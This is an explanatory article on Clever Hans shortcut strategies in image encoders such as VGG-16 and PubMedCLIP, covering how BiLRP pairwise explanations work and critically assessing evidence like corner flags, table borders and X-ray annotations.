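# Clever Hans strategies in self-supervised and CLIP image encoders: what pairwise explanations found

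## Image encoders, Clever Hans strategies and pairwise explanations

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation. Other software works with these numbers instead of the pixels. A search tool finds pictures whose numbers resemble those of a query, and a hospital with only a few hundred labelled scans, too few to train a whole network, can train a small classifier on the numbers. Engineers reuse one encoder for many tasks, so a fault in it can affect all of them.

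The Clever Hans effect, named after a horse, is a fault that is hard to notice because the model's output looks right. An encoder may give two chest X-rays a high similarity, and the two patients may really have the same disease, while the similarity comes from lettering on both films. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (preprint August 2024; *Nature Machine Intelligence*, March 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues reported faults of this kind in PubMedCLIP, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. They used pairwise explanations, which divide the similarity of two images among pairs of regions, one from each image.

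### The horse and the watermark

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher. In the early 1900s, he answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him by controlling who knew the answer, and reported the results in *Clever Hans* (1907). Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. When he wore large blinders, he was correct 89% of the time with the questioner in view and 6% with the questioner out of sight. Pfungst traced the signal to small head movements that questioners made without realizing it. They leaned forward a little after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads slightly upward when the count reached the right number, which stopped it.

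Watching the questioners had suggested the cue to Pfungst, and he then confirmed it by giving the signal on purpose. As he put it, "artificial synthesis became the test of the correctness of analytical observation". He asked for 13 taps but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent until 14, Hans tapped 14.

In machine learning, a model uses a Clever Hans strategy when it reaches a correct output by relying on a feature that is irrelevant to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the subject, notes that researchers seldom define the term formally and treats it as another word for a shortcut. These strategies are troublesome because they produce correct outputs, which people usually don't investigate as they would errors.

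Clever Hans strategies have also been found in ordinary supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled images. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds statistics of local image patterns to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60%. The researchers then drew heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the classifier's output. The heatmaps showed that the deep network relied mostly on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on a copyright tag in the lower left corner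 of the image.

About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. It appeared in both the training and test images, so the problem could not be detected from a good test score, and it had gone unnoticed through years of the benchmark's use. Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the classifier roughly as Pfungst had tested Hans. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse.

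Only one horse picture in five had a tag, so the classifier must also have used other cues. When the researchers grouped the heatmaps of all the horse images by pattern, they found four strategies. Two used the tag, one in portrait and one in landscape pictures. Another used the horse with its rider, and the last used the wooden hurdles of show-jumping events. The deep network also had a Clever Hans strategy. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that a program had added to make the pictures square, which in that class was mostly plain blue. A Clever Hans finding therefore applies to one model and one cue, often on only some of the images, and needs to be checked again before it is applied to a similar model.

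### What encoders learn and how they compare images

The Fisher vector classifier had an output for "horse", so the researchers could ask which pixels had raised it. An encoder instead maps an image x to a representation Φ(x), a list of perhaps hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which don't correspond to a named class. But one can ask how the encoder relates two images. Their similarity score is the dot product of their representations, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists.

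y(x, x') = Φ_1(x) · Φ_1(x') + Φ_2(x) · Φ_2(x') + …

The score is high when the same entries are large in both lists, and it has no fixed maximum. Many applications divide it by the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors, which gives the cosine similarity, but Kauffmann and colleagues explain the plain dot product.

An encoder's training determines how it arrives at the entries in its representations, and the encoders in the 2024 study were trained differently. SimCLR learns from images alone. A program makes two altered copies of each photograph by randomly cropping and resizing it, shifting its colours and adding blur. Training then adjusts the network so that the two copies receive similar representations and copies of different photographs receive dissimilar ones. Researchers call this a contrastive objective. The network can meet it using any features that survive the alterations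 and distinguish one photograph from another.

Like SimCLR, Barlow Twins makes altered copies of each image and pulls their representations together. This alone could lead to collapse, where every image gets the same representation, so all copies match perfectly but the representation is useless. SimCLR prevents collapse by pushing the representations of different photographs apart, while Barlow Twins penalises entries of the representation that duplicate one another's information. Both encoders are self-supervised, meaning they are trained on images without labels.

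CLIP learns from a very large number of captioned pictures that its developers gathered from the Internet. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training makes a picture's representation more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of other pictures' captions. PubMedCLIP is a CLIP model trained further on ROCO, a collection of radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues group all four encoders under unsupervised learning because none of them needs labels for a particular task. But people write the captions, and a caption can repeat words that are visible in the picture.

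Kauffmann and colleagues think these training rules explain much of what they found. Text and faces help match a picture to its caption, so CLIP's training favours them. Random crops favour whatever sits in the middle of the frame, because most crops keep it. They infer this from the different cues the encoders use on the same images. The inference is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different pictures from SimCLR and Barlow Twins, so comparing the finished encoders cannot fully separate the effect of the training rule from that of the training data.

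No one specified which images these encoders should treat as similar, so whether a similarity is correct has to be judged by a later task. Kauffmann and colleagues count a high similarity score as correct when both images belong to a class that matters for that task, for instance when both patients have COVID-19. They count the reason for the score as wrong when it has nothing to do with that class. Sensitivity to lettering is therefore a serious fault in an encoder used to diagnose pneumonia, but not in one used to sort street signs. They are concerned about reuse because the people who build a classifier on an encoder may not know which features it favours.

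### From LRP to BiLRP

The heatmaps of 2019 came from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. The method starts from a number that a network has computed and passes it back, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of it. One step shows the principle. Suppose a neuron holds 10 units of relevance, and two neurons in the layer below contributed 4 and 1 to its activation. LRP passes 8 units to the one and 2 to the other, in proportion to what they contributed. Had the contributions been 6 and −1, the shares would have been 12 and −2, and the negative share would mark evidence against the output. The general rule is

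R_j = Σ_k [ z_jk / Σ_i z_ik ] · R_k

where R_k is the relevance of neuron k in the upper layer, z_jk is the contribution of the lower neuron j to it, and i runs over all neurons in the lower layer. The shares always add up to the amount that the upper neuron held. A program repeats the step down to the pixels, whose scores then add up to the original output. This separates LRP from methods that measure how the output would react to a small change in each pixel. LRP divides up the output itself.

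A similarity score does not fit this scheme, because it depends on two images at once and depends on them through multiplication. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, begin with the simplest possible encoder, one that merely multiplies the pixels by a table of weights W. Written out, its similarity score is

y(x, x') = Σ_i Σ_i' ⟨W_i, W_i'⟩ · x_i · x'_i'

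where x_i is pixel i of the first image, x'_i' is pixel i' of the second, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product of the weights that belong to the two pixels. Every term contains one pixel from each image, and no term belongs to one image alone. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, reach the same conclusion for encoders of text: methods that score single features do not suffice for a similarity, and one needs second-order methods, which score pairs.

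BiLRP is such a method, and the one behind the 2024 findings. Its formula is short:

BiLRP(y) = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x'))

The index k now runs over the entries, or dimensions, of the representation. For each dimension, a program runs ordinary LRP twice, from Φ_k(x) down to the pixels of the first image and from Φ_k(x') down to the pixels of the second. It then multiplies every pixel score of the first image by every pixel score of the second (the ⊗ operation), which gives a table with one cell for each pair of pixels. Finally, it adds up the tables from all dimensions. A pair of features gets a large score when both are present and the encoder responds to both in the same dimension.

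Eberle and colleagues first derived the method in a form that passes relevance from pairs of neurons to pairs of neurons, but the computation at each layer then grows with the square of the number of neurons, which is too much for a large network. They then proved that the formula above gives exactly the same result with 2h scores per neuron, where h is the number of dimensions in the representation. For one large network, they reduced h to 100 by random projection and found that the explanations remained detailed enough.

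The full table is too big to look at, since two images of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Kauffmann and colleagues used, have 50,176 pixels each and make about 2.5 billion pairs. The researchers therefore add up the scores within small square patches and draw the results as lines, each joining a patch in one image to a patch in the other. In the drawings of Eberle and colleagues, red lines raise the similarity, blue lines lower it, and stronger colour means a larger contribution. Kauffmann and colleagues leave out contributions close to zero. This keeps the picture legible, but many small contributions can add up to a large one, so readers cannot tell from a few bold lines between two captions what fraction of the score the captions account for.

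Eberle and colleagues proved that BiLRP has a conservation property, meaning that the scores of all pairs add up to the similarity score. The proof holds for deep rectifier networks with zero biases. A rectifier network's neurons pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and a bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its input regardless of the image. A bias can activate a neuron when nothing in the layer below does, and LRP then has no neuron in that layer to assign the relevance to. Most trained networks have biases, including the ResNet50-type networks that Kauffmann and colleagues studied, so the theorem does not guarantee an exact sum for them.

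Even an exact sum wouldn't show that each pair got the right share, since there are many ways to divide 7 among four pairs. The rule for dividing matters in practice. The version of LRP that Eberle and colleagues use has a setting, γ, that gives extra weight to positive connections. With γ at zero, BiLRP becomes a simpler method that multiplies second derivatives by pixel values, and these derivatives become noisy in deep networks. Eberle and colleagues tested their choice on a small network for which they knew the right answer, but nobody has such an answer for large encoders.

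### A worked example with text and lungs

An encoder might have two dimensions, the first responding to text on an X-ray and the second to signs of lung disease. If it represents one patient's image as (3, 1) and another's as (2, 1), the similarity score of the two images is 3 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 7.

The first dimension's value comes entirely from the text in both images, so LRP gives the text a score of 3 in one image and 2 in the other, and gives the lungs 0 in both. BiLRP then multiplies these scores, which puts 6 in the text-text cell and 0 in the other three. The second dimension adds 1 to the lung-lung cell.

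| | Text in second image | Lung in second image |
|---|---|---|
| **Text in first image** | 6 | 0 |
| **Lung in first image** | 0 | 1 |

Both patients are ill and the encoder gives their images a high similarity score, but six sevenths of that score comes from the text in the images. In a drawing, a thick line would connect the two pieces of text and a thin line would connect the two pairs of lungs.

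Real dimensions seldom respond to only one feature. Suppose 2 of the 3 in the first image came from text and 1 from the lung, while the 2 in the second image still came from text alone. The score is still 7, but the cell for text and text now holds 4, and the cell that pairs the lung of the first image with the text of the second holds 2. A line between two unlike things means that the encoder uses one number for both.

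A heatmap of one image cannot show why two images are similar, because the similarity depends on the features of both. If the first image, (3, 1), is paired instead with an image whose representation is (0, 7), with no text and strong signs of disease, the score is again 7, but all of it now comes from the lungs. A heatmap of the features that the encoder registers in the first image would look the same in both comparisons, with text much stronger than lung.

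One could repair the heatmap by fixing the partner image and measuring how much each part of the first image adds to that pair's score. For the original pair, this would give 6 for text and 1 for lung, the row totals of the table. These totals are informative, but they don't show which parts of the two images were matched. Suppose text matches text for 4 points and lung matches lung for 4 in one pair of images, while in another pair text matches lung for 4 and lung matches text for 4. Each image's heatmap would show 4 for text and 4 for lung in both cases, and only the table of pairs would show that the first encoder compares like with like while the second confuses lettering with tissue.

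Kauffmann and colleagues also value pairwise explanations because they can lead an analyst to a cue that the analyst didn't already suspect. Simpler tools are enough to test a suspected cue. The analyst can sort the images by whether they have the cue and see whether the representations fall into separate groups. A pairwise explanation only shows where the cue is, though, and a person has to identify it. If a line ends in the corner of an X-ray, something in that corner matters to the score, and a person looking at the picture decides that it is the lettering and not, say, the black margin around it.

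### How a classifier inherits a cue, and when it does not

People mostly use an encoder by training a downstream classifier on its representations while leaving the encoder itself fixed. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that a flawed similarity can pass into such a classifier, and for one common type the argument is a line of algebra. A linear support vector machine multiplies each entry of the representation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant θ. It reports one class if the total f(x) is above zero and the other if it is below. Training builds the list of weights as a weighted sum of the representations of the training images x_i. One can therefore write the classifier as

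f(x) = Σ_i α_i · k(x, x_i) + θ

where k(x, x_i) is the dot product of the representations of the new image and training image i. That is the same similarity score that BiLRP explains. The number α_i is positive for training images of the one class, negative for those of the other, and zero for images that play no part. Each verdict on a new patient is thus a weighted sum of similarities to earlier patients. If text makes up most of each similarity, it can make up most of the verdict.

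The two-dimensional encoder shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the training set holds one ill patient whose X-ray carries text, encoded as (2, 1), and one healthy patient whose X-ray carries none, encoded as (0, 0). The support vector machine that separates the two images with the widest margin has α = 0.4 for the ill patient and θ = −1, and the healthy patient's term is always zero. Its weights are 0.8 for text and 0.4 for lung. Both features predict the training labels perfectly, so text gets twice the weight of lung only because the encoder expresses it twice as strongly in the ill patient's image.

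Now change one thing and give the healthy training patient text as well, so that this image becomes (2, 0). The encoder is the same and the ill patient's image is the same. The best separation now has α = 2 for the ill patient, α = −2 for the healthy one and θ = −1, which gives text a weight of 0 and lung a weight of 2. The two classifiers behave very differently on new patients:

| New patient | Representation | f(x) if only the ill training patient had text | f(x) if both training patients had text |
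|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, with text | (3, 1) | 1.8 (ill) | 1 (ill) |
| Healthy, with text | (3, 0) | 1.4 (ill) | −1 (healthy) |
| Ill, no text | (0, 1) | −0.6 (healthy) | 1 (ill) |

The classifier in the third column wrongly classifies the healthy patient as ill and misses the ill patient without text. The classifier in the last column gets all three patients right, although the encoder's similarities depend on text as much as before. The new patient in the first row has a similarity of 7 to the ill training patient, 6 of it from text, and 6 to the healthy one, all of it from text. Subtracting one similarity from the other cancels the contribution of the text. BiLRP would draw the same thick line between the new patient's lettering and the ill training patient's for both classifiers, because it explains the encoder, which has not changed.

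Inheritance is therefore possible but not certain, and depends largely on whether the cue correlates with the label in the classifier's training data. The encoder still makes inheritance more likely. In the second training set the classifier needs a weight of 2 on the lungs, compared with weights of 0.8 and 0.4 in the first, and a large weight also amplifies any noise in the lung entry. Many training methods penalise large weights, which favours cues that the encoder expresses strongly. Kauffmann and colleagues make the related point that when an encoder suppresses most of the relevant feature, even a mild accidental correlation can determine what the classifier uses.

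A classifier can also put a heavy weight on an embedding entry that contributes almost nothing to most similarity scores. A pairwise explanation without a suspicious line therefore does not rule out Clever Hans strategies in the classifiers that people later build on the encoder, so those classifiers have to be tested separately.

Three questions apply to every reported case. The first is what the explanation highlighted, in which encoder and on which images. The second is how the researchers independently tested that interpretation, for example with an insertion test, in which they add the suspected cue to images and measure how the output changes. The third is whether a downstream classifier lost accuracy on the subgroup of images where the cue was absent or misleading, or worked without the cue.

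## VGG-16: corner flags, table borders and faces

Eberle and colleagues first applied BiLRP to similarities between images in 2020. They explained VGG-16, an image classifier trained on labelled pictures, so their study provides no evidence about encoders trained without labels. It is a forerunner of the 2024 work by Kauffmann and colleagues, who present their results as the first to show that Clever Hans effects are widespread in unsupervised learning.

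A classifier can serve as an encoder if one uses its internal values from before the classification step. VGG-16 passes an image through a stack of layers that respond to local patterns. Five pooling layers shrink the result along the way by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Eberle and colleagues took representations after each pooling layer, at layers 5, 10, 17, 24 and 31, and scored pairs of images by the dot product of their representations. Layer 31 is the last layer before the classification layers.

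The researchers began with layer 31 and photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, the benchmark with the copyright tags. Some explanations looked sensible, matching two birds at the eyes and two aeroplanes at the front of the fuselage. In other pairs, a horse's muzzle matched a sheep's head, and a small white calf at the edge of one picture accounted for a similarity that the researchers had expected to come from two large animals. Two cats in a cluttered scene did not match at all. These results are odd, but calling them Clever Hans strategies would be a stretch, because nobody had set a task in which matching the calf was wrong.

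### Still objects and the invariance score

Sports videos supplied such a task. For many purposes an encoder should represent a diver in much the same way before and after she turns in the air, a property called invariance. A collapsed encoder would be perfectly invariant, so a measure of invariance must also reward telling different things apart. Eberle and colleagues used a ratio:

INV = (average similarity of nearby frames in one video) / (average similarity of all pairs of frames)

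The score is the average similarity of frames at most five frames apart, divided by the average similarity of frames paired without regard to video or time. On the UCF Sports Action collection, it rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31.

The researchers then applied BiLRP to some of the neighbouring frames used to calculate the 4.00. For the diver, the similarity came from parts of her rotating body, as one would hope. In a clip of a footballer taking a corner kick, some of the similarity came from the player, who was moving from right to left, but a sizable amount came from the stationary corner flag behind him. In a golf clip, a small red object in the grass contributed. Eberle and colleagues remark that a person looking through the videos would probably have missed it.

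The two frames belong together, so a high similarity is correct. But the flag looks the same in both, so matching it requires no invariance to movement. The flag also raises the score, because it adds to the similarity of frames within one clip but adds little to comparisons with clips that have no flag. As an invented example, suppose nearby frames had an average similarity of 8 and all pairs an average of 2, for a score of 8/2 = 4. If 3 of the 8 points came from objects that never moved, the rest of the picture would account for a score of only 2.5. The study gives no estimate of how much of the real 4.00 came from still objects.

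The comparison method may be partly at fault, regardless of what VGG-16 learned. At layer 31, a frame of 128 by 128 pixels becomes a 4 by 4 grid with 512 values at each position. The dot product compares only values at the same position in both frames, which favors stationary objects. A corner flag stays in the same cell, while a player who crosses the picture moves to another. Each cell draws on a wide area of the image, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Eberle and colleagues suggest combining future invariance measures with optical flow, which estimates how each part of a picture moves between frames, so that a measure could separate matches on moving objects from matches on stationary ones.

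They did not test this interpretation by removing the flag. The evidence for both the corner flag and the red object is a few drawings of selected frames. A removal test would paint the flag out of both frames and measure how far their similarity fell, much as an earlier group had erased the copyright tag from the horse picture. The test would have to cover the whole video collection to show whether such objects affect the score of 4.00. Later work on pairwise explanations includes such tests. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) ranks parts of a picture and its caption by importance, masks them step by step and records the similarity. In one example, masking the faces of a smiling man and child, along with selected words of the caption, lowered the similarity to below average.

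### Rotated illustrations

VGG-16 had a related weakness on old woodcuts and diagrams. Eberle and colleagues worked with the Sphaera Corpus, 358 scanned astronomy textbooks from the fifteenth to the seventeenth century. Historians look for illustrations that appear in more than one book to help them reconstruct who borrowed from whom. The researchers chose two pairs of illustrations, and in each pair one picture was a rotated version of the other. VGG-16 correctly gave both pairs a high similarity, but according to the explanations, the similarity came mainly from elements that rotation leaves in place. These were at the centre of the picture in one pair and at the border in the other.

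If the score depends on a centre point or a frame, the encoder could fail to recognise a rotated diagram without either, and could match two unrelated diagrams with similar frames. A historian who saw only the scores might miss this and conclude that the encoder recognises a diagram in any orientation.

Eberle and colleagues tried a repair that leaves the encoder alone and changes the comparison:

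y_new(x, x') = max over τ, τ' of y(τ(x), τ'(x'))

Here τ and τ' are the rotations or reflections applied to the two pictures. A program computes the similarity for every combination and keeps the highest. In new explanations of the same two pairs, some rotated elements now matched, including the letters "tic" in one diagram. In the other pair, the triangular shadow of a planet still contributed little, although it is much of what the picture is about.

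The researchers present this as a partial fix, and their only evidence for it is the explanations of two pairs. They did not measure whether the new score finds more of the right illustrations. A higher score would not show that it does, because the maximum includes the original orientation, so the new score can never be lower than the old one, whether or not the pictures are related. They write that a thorough repair would require screening the explanations of many pairs and systematically turning the results into changes to the model.

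### Table borders and the bigram network

The textbooks also contain thousands of pages of numerical tables. Two tables are the same if they hold the same numbers, even if different printers set them in different type and spread them over different numbers of pages. Ruled lines around the columns are almost no evidence that two tables are the same, so they are a wrong reason to judge them similar.

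Eberle and colleagues built an encoder for the task, the bigram network, which counts pairs of adjacent digits. It learned to recognise single digits from a few hundred labelled examples and produces ten maps of the page, one for each digit, with high values where that digit appears. The remaining steps are fixed by hand. To find "25", a program shifts the map for 5 sideways so that it lies over the map for 2 and takes the smaller of the two values at each point, which is high only where both digits are present. It tries several shifts, because printers spaced digits differently, and keeps the best one. It then adds up the values over the whole page. The representation is a list of 100 numbers, one for each pair from 00 to 99, and does not record where on the page a pair stood.

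They compared this network with layer 17 of VGG-16 on two tables whose content they had confirmed by hand to be identical. For the bigram network, BiLRP linked matching digits, including sequences printed in different places on the two pages. The links for VGG-16 did not distinguish between different pairs of digits, and part of the similarity came from the table borders. Eberle and colleagues concluded that BiLRP had clearly shown the bigram network to be superior for this task, and stressed that a single pair of tables had been enough to show it.

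One pair of tables is weak evidence for ranking two encoders. The drawing suggests what contributed to one correct similarity, but it doesn't show how often VGG-16 would prefer a wrong table to the right one. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2023) also explained a single pair of tables. It described VGG-16's similarity as based predominantly on table borders and other irrelevant matches, although the similarity was about as strong as the bigram network's. This agrees with the 2020 finding but is the same kind of evidence.

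The 2023 work also showed that accuracy can hide this sort of fault. The researchers trained the digit recogniser once on digits alone and once with added patches from pages without tables. Both versions classified digits with 95 to 96% accuracy. On whole pages, however, almost 60% of the first version's activity fell outside the digits, on features such as text and geometric drawings. The extra patches reduced this to 9%.

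Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2024), in *Historical insights at scale*, then ran a test with labels on 71 pages of tables that give the Sun's position in the zodiac through the year. They used half the pages as labelled examples and gave each remaining page the label of its nearest neighbour, repeating the procedure with ten random seeds. Purity, which measures how far pages grouped together belong together, was 90% for the bigram counts, 81% for a simpler version that summed the bigram maps directly, 78% for counts of single digits and 64% for VGG-16.

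VGG-16 was the worst of the four at this task, as the explanations had suggested, but the comparison does not establish whether borders were the cause. The digit-based methods had learned from digits in the same books, which would give them an advantage even on pages without lines, and VGG-16 may simply be poor at reading small print. The 2024 test also used VGG-16 features from after the last convolutional block, pooled over the page, whereas the 2020 explanation used layer 17. The comparison did not include running VGG-16 on scans with the ruled lines erased, which would have tested the role of the borders directly.

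### Faces and the choice of layer

In their 2020 study, Eberle and colleagues used explanations to predict which layer of VGG-16 would be most useful for new tasks, then tested the prediction on classifiers. They used two collections of face photographs, Unconstrained Facial Images and Labeled Faces in the Wild, along with the Sphaera illustrations. From each collection they took a test image and the most similar training image, and explained the similarity at layers 17 and 31.

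At layer 31, most of the similarity came from a few features, which were the eyes or the nose in the faces and a small set of lines in the illustrations. At layer 17, the explanations covered much more of each picture. The researchers worried that layer 31 had specialised in its original classification task and kept too little of the rest of the picture to tell people apart, so they expected it to transfer badly. This concern differs from the one about the corner flag, because eyes and noses are good evidence of who someone is.

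To test this, they trained linear support vector machines on the representations from all five layers. The table shows the share of test images each classifier labelled correctly. The last row shows the invariance scores from the sports videos.

| | Classes | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained Facial Images | 605 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
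| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 61 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Sphaera illustrations | 111 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Invariance score (sports videos) | – | 2.30 | 2.31 | 2.43 | 2.87 | 4.00 |

Layer 17 did best on all three collections and layer 31 did worse, as predicted. Someone choosing a layer by its invariance score would have picked layer 31, the worst of the five for faces. The evidence for faces is stronger than the evidence for corner flags or table borders, because the accuracy test could have contradicted the prediction.

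However, the explanations were a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. They showed the same narrowing at layer 31 in all three collections, but accuracy there was 43 percentage points lower than at layer 17 on the first set of faces, 17 points lower on the second and only 2 points lower on the illustrations.

The reason for the drop is also uncertain. Eberle and colleagues attribute it to overspecialisation, but they fed the faces to the network at only 64 by 64 pixels. At that size, layer 31 has a grid of 2 by 2 positions and 2,048 numbers, while layer 17 has 8 by 8 positions and 16,384 numbers. The smaller grid alone may have removed some of the facial detail. Size cannot explain the whole pattern, since layer 5 has more numbers than any of the others and still did worse than layer 17. Repeating the test at 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for VGG-16, would help to separate the two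 explanations, because layer 31 would then have a grid of 7 by 7.

A classifier built on layer 31 labelled 96% of the illustrations correctly, even though, according to the explanations, the similarity of rotated pairs came from the centre and the border. Eberle and colleagues split the illustrations at random into training and test images and did not report accuracy on rotated ones separately, so the test does not show whether relying on the centre and border causes errors when a diagram is rotated.

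## PubMedCLIP: written annotations on chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues concluded that PubMedCLIP represents COVID-19 patients' X-rays as similar because of writing on them, and that a diagnostic classifier built on it therefore diagnoses COVID-19 in people who don't have it. They measured the classifier's errors separately for two sources of chest X-rays, so they came closer than the VGG-16 studies to testing whether a suspicious match causes errors.

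### The merged X-ray collection

In *Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain*, Eslami, de Melo and Meinel (2021) introduced PubMedCLIP as a component for systems that answer questions about medical images. For its further training, they used ROCO, a collection of more than 80,000 pictures from medical articles with their captions. ROCO contains ultrasound, MRI, PET and other scans as well as X-rays, covering the body from head to feet, although Kauffmann and colleagues describe the training data as a very large collection of X-ray scans. Authors often add arrows and letters to journal figures and explain them in the caption, so preserving these marks would help a model learn to match images with captions.

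Kauffmann and colleagues imitated the early months of the pandemic, when developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients and supplemented them with older images. They took 2,597 X-rays that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had collected at a single hospital between 1992 and 2015, so none can show COVID-19. They added 535 X-rays from a public GitHub collection, 342 of COVID-19 patients and 193 of other patients.

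Cohen, Morrison and colleagues (*COVID-19 Image Data Collection*, 2020) gathered the GitHub images from journal articles and websites such as Radiopaedia, sometimes extracting them from PDFs. The images came from hospitals in 26 countries, and the compilers had no control over what happened to a picture between the hospital's archive and the published page. They warned that the collection is "very biased and unbalanced" and therefore hard to use as a benchmark.

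Kauffmann and colleagues divided the patients between training and testing, so that no patient appeared in both.

| | GitHub, COVID-positive | GitHub, COVID-negative | NIH, COVID-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training images** | 272 | 168 | 2,552 |
| **Test images** | 70 | 25 | 45 |

They left PubMedCLIP fixed and trained a linear support vector machine on its representations to separate COVID-positive from COVID-negative images.

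### What the explanations highlighted

The preprint shows BiLRP drawings for two pairs of COVID-positive X-rays. In both, lines connect text-like annotations on one image to those on the other. Further pairs in the supplement, each from a single source and class, look similar, with lines ending at annotations rather than in the lungs. The type and position of the annotations differ by source, and are fairly uniform in the NIH images but varied in the GitHub images.

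These drawings show a handful of pairs the researchers selected. The preprint does not report how much of the similarity comes from the annotated areas, either in these pairs or across all the COVID-positive images.

Kauffmann and colleagues also plotted the representations of the whole dataset using t-SNE, a method that places each one as a point on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours close. They coloured the points by source and diagnosis. The clusters followed the source more than the diagnosis. COVID-positive images clustered in certain areas but overlapped heavily with the COVID-negative images from GitHub. PubMedCLIP's representations evidently carry a lot of information about where an X-ray came from. The plot does not show which feature carries this information, because any consistent difference between the two sources would produce the same clusters.

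Such plots can also miss information. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) examined six image-text encoders trained on chest X-rays. PCA, another way of reducing representations to two dimensions, showed no clear separation of men and women. Yet a linear classifier recovered the patient's sex from the representations of one encoder, MedImageInsight, with an AUC of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They add that information in a representation does not necessarily influence a later diagnosis.

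Kauffmann and colleagues applied ordinary LRP to the support vector machine to see what influenced its diagnoses. They drew heatmaps of correctly classified X-rays and averaged the heatmaps over each group of images. Annotations contributed strongly to COVID-positive diagnoses. They also contributed to COVID-negative diagnoses, but those annotations were consistently in the upper right corner. The averages are better evidence than the BiLRP pairs because nobody picked the images used for the averages. However, averaging blurs marks that move from image to image, so marks in a fixed position show up more clearly.

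### Ten false positives

The preprint reports a class-balanced accuracy of 88.6%, which is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images. The classifier got every NIH image right. On the GitHub images alone, its class-balanced accuracy was 75.2%. Its false positive rate, the share of COVID-negative images that it labelled positive, was 14% on the full test set and 40% on the GitHub images.

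Both false positive rates come from the same mistakes. The test set had 70 negative images, and 14% of 70 is about 10. Of those 70, 25 came from GitHub, and 40% of 25 is also 10. The positive images all came from GitHub, so they are the same in both calculations. The overall accuracy implies that the classifier recognised about 64 of the 70 positives. (These counts would give 75.7% accuracy on the GitHub images, slightly more than the reported 75.2%.) Accuracy is lower on the GitHub subset only because it leaves out 45 easy negatives.

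Ten errors in 25 images is a rate of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 23% to 59%. The interval should be somewhat wider if several of the images show the same patient. The difference between the sources is much more certain than the rate. If ten errors were distributed at random among the 70 negative images, all ten would be among the 25 from GitHub about once in 120,000 tries.

Simply labeling every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would identify all 70 positives and 45 of the 70 negatives correctly, for a class-balanced accuracy of 82.1%, only 6.5 points below the classifier's. On the GitHub images alone, this rule would score 50%. The classifier scored 75.2% there and correctly rejected 15 of the 25 negatives, so it must have used something besides the source of the image. That could be signs of disease, or another cue that happens to differ between GitHub's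 positive and negative images.

The overall figures also depend on the mix of sources in the test set. GitHub supplied only 168 of the 2,720 negatives in the training data. If the test set had the same mix, the same classifier would have had a false positive rate of about 2.5% and seemed nearly ready for use. Kauffmann and colleagues warn that an overall score can hide this weakness, and their results support the warning.

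### Writing, source or illness

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the ten errors to annotations, but explain them in two ways. In the main text, they say that reliance on written annotations makes it hard to separate GitHub's positive images from its negative ones, because both contain writing. In the supplement, they say that GitHub's negative images lack the corner marks typical of NIH images. The classifier learned to associate those marks with a negative result because NIH supplied most of the negatives.

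Editing the images could test the two versions. If writing on GitHub images makes the classifier more likely to predict positive, erasing it should remove many of the false positives. If the missing NIH mark causes the false positives, erasing the writing would change little, and pasting an NIH mark into the upper right corner should reduce them. The preprint reports neither test. It also does not compare the error rates of GitHub negatives with and without annotations, although 25 images would have been too few for a firm answer.

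Without such tests, other features that distinguish the two sources could explain the errors equally well. All NIH training images were negative, while 62% of the GitHub training images were positive. Kauffmann and colleagues amplified this imbalance by weighting the two classes equally to compensate for the shortage of positive images. With 272 positives and 2,720 negatives, each positive image counted ten times as much as a negative one, so positives outweighed negatives among the GitHub images by 2,720 to 168, or about 16 to 1. A classifier that could recognise GitHub images but not diagnose them would do best in training by calling them all positive, whichever feature it used to recognise them.

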